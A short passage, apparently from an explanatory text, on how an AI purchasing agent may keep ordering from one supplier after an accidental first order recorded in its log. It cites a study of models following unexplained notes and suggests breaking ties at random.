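The mark does not stop the agent from repeating itself. Four of Nakayashiki's models often followed a note that gave no reason, and an agent that copies its past orders may keep buying from A even though the log records the first order as an accident. But this preference concerns one supplier and cannot spread to repair firms. The owner could remove it by having the software choose a supplier at random whenever the log records a tie.
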